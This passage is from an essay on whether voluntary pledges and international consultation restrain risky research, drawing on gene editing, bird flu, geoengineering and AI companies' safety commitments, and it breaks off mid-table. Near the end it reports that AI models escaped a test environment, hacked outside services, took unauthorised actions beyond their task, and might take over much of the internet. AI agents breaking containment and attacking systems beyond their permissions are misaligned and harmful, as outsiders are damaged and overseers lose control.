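The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter the DNA of a human embryo, a change the child would pass on to later generations. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to use edited embryos to produce children until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus. They also acknowledged that each nation had final authority over what happened on its territory.

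He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, knew this advice well. At a meeting in California in January 2017, he told other scientists that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to do it five weeks later. Between the two events, a committee of the American academies published a report saying that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which the committee admitted were vague. The advice had been fairly clear in 2015, but it was now easier to read selectively.

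He Jiankui's experiment was meant to make the children of HIV-positive fathers resistant to the virus. In November 2018, a journalist found a description of it in a Chinese clinical trial register. He Jiankui then announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls, and a third gene-edited baby was born later.

Many people could have raised the alarm. Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, counted about 60 people outside the project who knew or suspected what was happening. Some objected in private. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that the experiment was risking the child's health, then asked not to be kept informed. Stephen Quake, a former supervisor, advised against the project but answered the news of a pregnancy with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Greely (2019), in *CRISPR'd Babies*, names seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge and did not speak up.

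The 2015 organisers called for a permanent international forum. Three years later, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called for one again, along with a register of planned experiments. The 60 confidants therefore had no international body to tell, though they could have told the Chinese authorities. He Jiankui heard objections from people he respected and faced no penalty for ignoring them. This is roughly what theory predicts when someone with a lot to gain receives private advice.

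The Chinese state later punished He Jiankui. It ordered his team to stop work three days after the news broke. An official investigation in Guangdong found that he had evaded supervision and raised his own funds (Xinhua, 2019). In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues also received prison terms, one of them suspended. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that the court found he had forged ethical review documents and acted for profit. Ferrell doubts that money was the motive, but in 2017 He Jiankui had asked a consultant to look for investors in a company for "genetic medical tourism".

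The court punished a breach of Chinese rules, not of the summit's advice. Foreign advice may have shaped some of those rules and certainly added to the embarrassment, but the case cannot show how much these influences mattered apart from the government's own anger.

Commercial interest in editing embryos has returned. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos and wants to persuade the public that the benefits outweigh the risks. Unlike He Jiankui, who worked in secret, the company is campaigning openly. It has good reason to seek public acceptance first, because producing babies from edited embryos remains illegal in the United States.

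### The bird flu pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals, but both delayed publication.

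On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop work of this kind for 60 days so that governments and international organisations could discuss it. In February the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They recommended a longer pause but concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full. At the end of March the American board examined revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The papers appeared in May and June.

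On 23 January 2013, a little over a year after the pause began, the researchers declared it over in countries that had settled their safety rules. American-funded laboratories had to wait for new rules from the US government.

The consultation in Geneva clearly helped to extend the pause from 60 days to a year, and nobody is known to have broken the promise. But waiting required fairly little sacrifice, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm. They gave up only the follow-up work, and they got their papers published. The American government had also funded both projects. A scientist who defied the pause would have risked the next grant and might have brought on stricter rules for everyone.

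Governments could also impose binding measures. The Netherlands required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad. In October 2014 the United States stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and kept the restriction for three years. The Geneva meeting has a weakness as a model for AI, as does any forum where most participants do the work under discussion.

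### The balloon that never flew

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard project on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Frank Keutsch, David Keith and their colleagues wanted to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres, release at most 2 kilograms of a material such as chalk dust, too little to affect the climate, and measure how it spread. In 2019 Harvard set up an independent advisory committee, which could recommend changes but had no veto. Although the committee was not an international body, it came to receive the objections from abroad.

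The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021, to test the equipment without releasing anything. In February the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the Nordic countries and Russia, joined three Swedish environmental groups in writing to the committee, asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that nobody had consulted the Saami and argued that the technology was too dangerous to develop at all.

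On 31 March 2021 the committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had held discussions in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company due to launch the balloon, called the flight off at the same time. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without flying the balloon, and Keutsch said he wanted to pursue other research in the field.

This is the only one of the four acts that counts as stopped outright. It is uncertain how much credit the committee deserves, since the flight could not have taken place without the launch company. The Saami Council had no legal power over the committee or the company, but it succeeded because both cared about its objections and one of them controlled the launch site.

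Harvard's restraint did not bind anyone else. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking permission, and it sold "cooling credits" to customers. Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious team went ahead even though the most cautious and best-equipped team had held back.

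### Why two groups waited, and where an AI developer stands

| | Haida company | He Jiankui | Flu researchers | SCoPEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | A village | Funds he raised himself | Mainly public research agencies | Harvard and private donors |
| Who knew beforehand | The villagers and some officials | About 60 confidants | The whole field | The public |
| Who else could do it | Anyone with a ship and iron | Many fertility and genetics laboratories | A few dozen laboratories | Few research teams, but also start-ups with cruder methods |
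| Government's part | Warned, then investigated | Prosecuted afterwards | Funded, advised and licensed | State-owned company withdrew |
| Prize for going ahead | Salmon and carbon credits | Fame and perhaps a business | Scientific credit, mostly already earned | Scientific results |

Four cases are too few to show how much each row matters, especially since the two actors who went ahead each had independent funding and hoped for commercial gain. Neither submitted their project to an international body, so their cases show that published advice did not lead them to consult one, but not what would have happened if one had examined their plans.

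The cases differ most clearly in their funding. The flu researchers and the Harvard team depended on institutions that had their own reasons to be careful, and expected to need them again. The Haida company and He Jiankui had funding that came with less scrutiny. George's Planktos stopped when its funding failed, but he was able to proceed with the village's money. An AI developer needs far more money than any of them, but its investors and chip suppliers generally profit from larger runs. A cloud company could refuse to host a run, much as the Swedish Space Corporation refused to launch a balloon, but a developer that owns its data centres does not face that risk.

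Peers have less influence over a company than over a university scientist, who needs colleagues to review papers and grant applications. AI researchers care what their colleagues think, and a developer that loses their respect may lose staff. However, a developer's closest peers are also its competitors, whose warnings are easier to dismiss.

Secrecy is harder for a frontier developer in one respect, since a data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide. The purpose and starting date of a training run are much easier to conceal. Hundreds of employees may know them but still stay silent, as He Jiankui's confidants did. A consultation body would need a way for insiders to report a planned run, and those insiders would need protection from their employers.

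The small number of frontier developers would make a voluntary pause easier to arrange. Thirty-nine scientists were able to pause nearly all the relevant flu research because few laboratories did it, and a comparable agreement in AI would need far fewer signatures. But each signature would matter more, because a single AI developer that kept training could gain a lead over all the others, while a flu laboratory that broke the pause would have gained a few publications. AI companies have also made voluntary pledges, but under much stronger competitive pressure than the flu researchers faced.

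The home government's reaction can matter more than any of this. Canada did not stop the ship, although it had a legal argument for doing so and had been warned in June 2012. The people who knew about the Chinese case gave China no such warning, but it acted within days once the story was public. A consultation body concerned about an American AI developer's training run might therefore achieve more by convincing the US government of the danger than by convincing the company. If the government wants the run for strategic reasons, foreign objectors lose their most promising way to influence it.

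The commercial prize is where the analogy with the two cautious groups is weakest. Suppose that renting one advanced chip costs $2 an hour. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle for 60 days, the length of the pause the flu researchers first promised, would then cost

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 60 = $288 million

The developer could reduce this loss by using the chips for other work, such as serving customers, but lost time would be harder to recover if a rival kept training.

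## Statistical studies and survey experiments on reputational pressure

Case histories can show how individual disputes unfolded, but there are too few of them to show how much effect outside pressure usually has. Researchers have tried to measure this with data on many countries, and with surveys that give people different versions of the same story. Almost all of this research concerns laws, treaties and human rights.

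### What it takes to show that pressure worked

Researchers usually estimate the effect of criticism by comparing governments that faced it with governments that did not, because nobody can observe what a criticized government would have done otherwise. This comparison misleads when critics choose their targets. Suppose they criticize ten countries with 40 cases of torture each and ignore ten others with 10 each. A year later, the first group has 35 cases each and the second still has 10. Criticism looks harmful if we compare the two groups in the second year, and useful if we look at the fall from 40 to 35, although that fall may only mean that the first year was unusually bad.

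Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar wealth, population and past conduct, but this does not correct for unmeasured differences. They can also look for an "instrument", something that makes criticism more likely but has no other connection with the outcome. The cleanest method is to assign criticism at random, so that the criticized and uncriticized groups otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers cannot assign UN resolutions this way, so studies of shaming randomize criticism in surveys, which measure opinions rather than what governments do.

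### Treaties with and without enforcement

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records for studies that had measured a treaty's impact. They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 best. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable benefit overall.

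Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those without. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for a consultation body, which can offer transparency and some oversight but no sanctions.

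The analysis covered only 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*. None of the comparisons tested a purely consultative forum. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that researchers may have studied some treaties too little to detect a benefit. The enforcement category doesn't clearly separate reputational pressure from formal penalties, since the plan for the review, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines and legal penalties.

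Trade treaties may owe part of their success to reciprocity. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange concessions, so a country harmed by a breach has reason to bring a claim. A government that tortures its own citizens does not deprive another state of such a benefit. Restraint in AI training is closer to trade in this respect, because each developer gains if its rivals also hold back.

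One finding is more encouraging for forums that only talk. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that treaties appeared to have their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when they came into force. He infers that treaties work mainly by spreading norms among the people who negotiate them. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, which would produce much the same data.

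Smaller negotiating forums also did somewhat better than large ones. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that drafters weaken a text each time they have to accommodate another country.

### Why a good compliance record can mean very little

States may keep most of their promises without any threat of punishment because they promised only what was easy to do, so their compliance does not show that punishment is unnecessary. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this with a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras switch to easier pieces and make few mistakes at concerts, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless.

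States also choose which promises to make, and they seldom negotiate agreements they expect a party to break constantly. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Compliance scores for AI companies are subject to the same selection effect. If a developer that always tests its models for 30 days promises to do so, it will have a perfect record, but the promise will have changed nothing.

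In one model of a tariff agreement, each side would charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Threatening two periods of higher tariffs is enough to stop both sides from cheating on a 5% reduction. Deeper cuts require longer punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

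Several famous agreements are shallow by this measure. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40% by 1985. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but most of the emission reductions came before states ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious, and several members deliberately broke it.

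One awkward exception is the START treaty, which cut the American and Soviet warheads it covered by about 40% with no formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. That may be true, but anyone can explain away a deep agreement by saying that the parties had come to want it. Their argument shows that high compliance is weak evidence that soft pressure works, but it doesn't show that soft pressure fails.

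### Shaming and backlash

In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Hafner-Burton examined public criticism of human rights abuses in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 each year by how many of three sources had criticised it: Amnesty International, the Western news magazines, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at each country's conduct a year later, controlling for its earlier conduct, wealth, population, form of government, treaties and wars.

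Torture and disappearances usually got slightly worse as the number of critics rose. Each additional critic was associated with an increase of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, on a scale from 0 to 2. Abuses of political rights, such as rigged elections, tended to decline, but in the basic analysis the change was too small to distinguish from chance. When Hafner-Burton used instrumental variables, the decline grew to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 6, just short of conventional statistical significance.

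Her instruments included the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN votes it missed. She acknowledges that they predicted criticism too weakly for her to conclude much about torture. The size of the armed forces is also a questionable instrument, since a large army may help a government repress people whether or not anyone criticises it.

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the pattern. It is easier for a leader to call an election than to control every police officer and prison guard. Some leaders also make a visible reform and then use violence to cancel its effect, for example by holding an election and beating up the opposition. A developer could respond to criticism similarly, by publishing a longer safety report while speeding up training.

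Other studies are more favourable. *Shame on You* (2008) examined 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995 and found that governments repressed people less after criticism. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* describes research on the activities of more than 400 human rights groups, which found that criticism helped mainly where local organisations and other outsiders were also pressing the government. Snyder (2019), however, calls the findings on shaming mixed and the theory behind it even weaker.

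The identity of the critic matters too. The University of Chicago's *When does shaming work* reports that Rochelle Terman, a political scientist who formerly worked for a human rights organisation, came to believe that shaming often provokes people to defend the practice under attack. In an essay for Public Seminar, she recalls that in 2014 the American senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside the Chinese embassy after a Chinese dissident. Some people in China responded by suggesting "Snowden Street" as the American embassy's new address, after the man who leaked US surveillance secrets.

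Terman and Erik Voeten studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine each other's human rights records and make non-binding recommendations. The review is one of the closest parallels to a consultation body in the statistical literature. States were gentler with their strategic partners than with other countries, but when they did criticise a partner, it accepted their recommendations more often than similar ones from states with which it had weaker ties. A state that accepts a recommendation may still not act on it. Terman discusses the research in an interview in CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*.

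Criticism from a friendly government carries more weight partly because that government has something to withhold. Terman, quoted in Inside Story, lists security cooperation, trade, membership of organisations and prestige. American allies may therefore be the governments best placed to influence a training run in the United States, but they are also the least likely to object in public. China would object more readily, but the United States could easily dismiss a warning from a competitor.

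### Ratings

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that grades other governments on their efforts against human trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a "watch list" just above Tier 3. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) tested whether these grades led countries to make trafficking a crime. It analysed up to 160 countries from 2000 to 2011, during which 107 of them passed a sufficiently strict law.

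In any given year, a country in the report was 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law as a country outside it. One of their models gives these figures by grade:

| Grade | Likelihood of passing a law in a given year, relative to an unlisted country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

Kelley and Simmons think Tier 1 countries may have been protecting their good grade. But some of the difference may have nothing to do with pressure. The department tended to leave out countries it knew little about or where it saw little trafficking, and those countries had less reason to change their laws. By the end of the period nearly every country was in the report, which left few unlisted countries for comparison.

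Downgrades provide better evidence. Countries that had dropped to the watch list or below for the first time were about twice as likely as others to pass a law three years later. The effect was weaker after two years and indistinguishable from chance after one. Kelley and Simmons also found no sign that the department gave bad grades to countries that were about to act anyway, although they accept that their analysis cannot establish causation.

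American power backed the grades, which Congress had linked to foreign aid. But the United States rarely cut aid because of them, and aid on its own had little effect on legislation. Pressure sometimes came from inside the rated country. When Honduras received a Tier 2 grade in 2004, the newspaper *El Heraldo* urged the Honduran government to do more, partly to keep American cooperation and partly because the government had a duty to.

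The study measured whether governments passed laws, which they can do without catching any traffickers. An AI consultation body could expect similar success in getting governments to adopt a notification law, which is public and easy to check. Checking whether a developer had removed dangerous material from its training data would be much harder.

### How banks and markets supply the penalty

Governments almost everywhere have adopted rules from two forums that cannot compel anyone. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues non-binding recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It also publishes lists of countries with inadequate safeguards. A bank that deals with a listed country must often check its customers there more closely, and it runs a greater risk that its own regulator will fine it for handling criminal money. The bank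 may respond by charging more for loans or closing accounts, and the country then loses business even though the task force has imposed no fine.

Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the task force's standards. In the International Monetary Fund paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that being on the "grey list", the milder of the two current lists, reduced foreign capital inflows by 7.6% of a country's annual output.

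The task force lists countries with weak institutions, which may themselves deter investors, so some of that loss might have happened without the listing. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them effective.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors, but its charter gives its decisions no legal force. In 1988 it asked large international banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 billion in ordinary business loans, for example, would need $8 billion. More than 100 countries adopted the standard.

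A bank with less capital than its competitors may have to pay more to borrow, and a foreign supervisor may refuse to let it open a branch. In January 1987, the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard. Japan and other countries then had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. A wider agreement followed in July 1988.

This kind of pressure weakens when a major financial centre delays adopting a standard. The European Union has twice postponed the Basel Committee's newer rules on trading risks, most recently to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face stricter requirements than American competitors. AI developers and their home governments make the same argument about each other.

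Non-binding bodies do not penalize businesses that profit from ignoring their advice. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from abroad, which is meant to protect poorer countries from losing them, but hospitals that needed staff still had a strong incentive to keep recruiting. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* surveyed people with knowledge of the subject in four high-income countries. After eleven months, and again after four years, most of them reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code.

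The market for AI currently looks more like the market for nurses than the market for bank loans. Banks make refusal expensive because they would share in any trouble that followed. A company that buys access to a model loses nothing if the developer ignored a consultation body while training it. Governments could change this by making customers, insurers or cloud companies liable for some of the harm, or by refusing to buy models from developers that had not consulted. The body's opinion would still be non-binding, but ignoring it could cost developers money.

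### What voters think of a broken promise

Foreign criticism might also work through voters. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), tested this with the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states set their own targets and face no sanctions for missing them. In their main experiment, in 2018, 2,884 Americans read about a future government that had promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Chance determined what the government then did, and whether the story included a passage in which many countries told the United States to be ashamed of itself. This is how many people approved of the government's conduct:

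| What the government did | Without foreign criticism | With foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Tingley and Tomz assigned the criticism at random, so it almost certainly caused the drop from 64% to 42%. Without criticism, a government that fully kept its promise scored only 9 points higher than one that made a token effort. If foreigners criticised only the government that made a token effort, the gap grew to about 30 points.

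Criticism did not further reduce support for a government that did nothing, since most people already disapproved. It therefore seems most useful against half measures. Laos defended its first Mekong dam by pointing out that it had consulted its neighbours, and a developer could similarly claim credit for attending a meeting while changing very little. These results suggest that the body could take away much of that credit by publishing a critical opinion.

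When the government apologized, admitting that its critics were right and promising to do more, the loss of support after a 5% cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling foreign critics not to meddle made little difference. Criticism from allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries, unlike in Terman and Voeten's study of governments.

The experiment measured what people thought immediately after reading a story. Outside a survey, many would never hear of the criticism, and few would base their vote on it. People who attend climate negotiations are nevertheless fairly optimistic about naming and shaming. In a survey of more than 800 of them, 77% supported it and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*.

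*International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports separate experiments in which even a voluntary commitment raised Americans' support for emissions policies. A developer's home government might likewise find it easier to defend a restriction on training if it had first made a public promise abroad, though this is a guess from climate policy. No published experiment appears to have tested how voters would react if a company or government went ahead with a training run against an international body's advice.

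### From national laws to a single training run

Soft pressure works best when outsiders can easily check what a government did, when the government gives up little by changing, and when critics repeat their criticism every year. It also helps if a bank, an ally or a domestic campaign has its own reason to act on the criticism. A standing rule that developers must notify a consultation body could meet most of these conditions, while a request to abandon a particular run meets almost none.

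The most obvious difference between trafficking policy and AI training is speed. Countries downgraded to the trafficking watch list reacted most clearly after three years. A developer could finish a 90-day training run and train several successors before comparable pressure took effect.

Secrecy is a further problem because these studies measure criticism of conduct that outsiders know about. Amnesty International can report on a prison after interviewing people who have left it, and anyone can read a criminal code. A consultation body cannot criticise a training run if the developer has concealed the run's start and purpose.

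The stakes also differ, because criminalizing trafficking takes legislative effort but rarely means giving up a strategic advantage. None of the effects measured here shows that criticism alone could outweigh such an advantage.

Finally, an average effect can obscure the case that matters under the unilateralist's curse, in which a single developer goes ahead. If a critical rating persuaded four out of five developers to postpone a dangerous run, a statistical study would find a large average effect, but the fifth developer would still train the model.

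## How AI companies have treated promises that nobody could enforce

Since 2023, AI companies have made public promises that carry no penalty if broken. Their record on these promises is the closest available evidence of how developers would treat a consultation body. It may make such a body look more effective than it would be, because companies choose what to promise, whereas the body could issue a critical opinion asking for something a company never agreed to.

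### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The government set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises. None of the eight commitments required a company to consult anyone before a training run.

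*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against the commitments, which it divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

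The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The results varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Half of the companies made no audio or visual models, so most of them got these points automatically |
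| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was especially vague |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only two showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
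| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

Wang and colleagues score weight security at 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their detailed results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which they list at 0% in one place and 100% in another. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment either way.

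The information-sharing scores are the most relevant to a consultation body. Every company had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and so received the point for belonging to a forum. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Companies readily joined forums, but there is much less evidence that they shared sensitive information in them.

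A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish their conduct under just one of the eight commitments. A company that protects its model weights very well might say nothing about it, since the details could help a thief. The true rate of compliance could therefore be well above 53%, or below it if companies' documents overstate what they do. Salesforce, for example, took credit for paying outsiders to find security flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

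Vague wording makes the scores harder to interpret. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned that point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. A consultation body that asked a developer to "take biological risks seriously" would have the same difficulty judging the reply.

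The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promise, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have been more careful to begin with, or they may have published more. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but they needed to do that anyway to sell the models, so by Downs and colleagues' standard that promise had almost no depth. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about it, which would help to show whether they changed anything.

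### The Seoul promise not to train

The companies came closer to addressing training in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included the leading American developers, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

The companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company was to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, this is a promise to stop a training run if necessary, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. The words "as appropriate" also let each company decide whether to assess the risks before training begins.

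The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the commitments after Seoul. The six original signatories missing from METR's list included Mistral AI and Zhipu.

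Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months, but missed that date in May and published the revision in August. Google had a framework, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing the model's safety document. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. The vague wording helped Google, because the commitments set no deadline for such documents and named nobody to rule on the dispute.

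Public promises thus led most of the signatories to write down what they would do in an emergency, some for the first time. This took little effort and was easy to check, like the trafficking laws that governments passed after the United States rated them poorly. It was little evidence of whether a company would give up a model.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Several companies have since made their restraint conditional on what their competitors do. In its February 2025 framework, Google warned that it might adopt some protective measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

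In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its competitors pressed ahead.

Conditional promises suit developers in a stag hunt, where each is willing to pause and fears only pausing alone. But one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. If company A may relax its safeguards when B does, and B when C does, then C's decision can lower the standard for all three. A consultation body might help here even without a veto. OpenAI's condition requires it to establish what its rival has done, and it could learn this sooner in a forum that includes both companies than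 from rumours and press reports.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

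The same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These breaches and the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal in June showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely and informed over 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic and other developers disclosed incidents of their own.

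On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

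Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Of these steps, Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators access. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

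### What the other companies replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of organisations to control the technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Río Negro's *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial y propuso controles obligatorios* (2026) describes Google's own proposal for 30-day safety audits before release and for an American standards body modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers.

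These replies committed the companies to little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Hassabis was no longer in charge of Google's models. He had become DeepMind's chair on 5 August, with fewer management duties. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* links that reorganisation to Google's effort to overtake its rivals. Other powerful people, including President Trump, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, rejected slowing down, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026).

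The companies also disagreed about what the law allowed. Competitors that agree to limit their output can break antitrust law, and Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. Both may be right, since a company can admit evaluators or postpone its own run without asking anyone, but an agreement between rivals to train more slowly is legally much riskier. An international consultation body could host talks between them but could not exempt them from antitrust law.

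### Runs that companies actually delayed

By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back training for reasons of safety:

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
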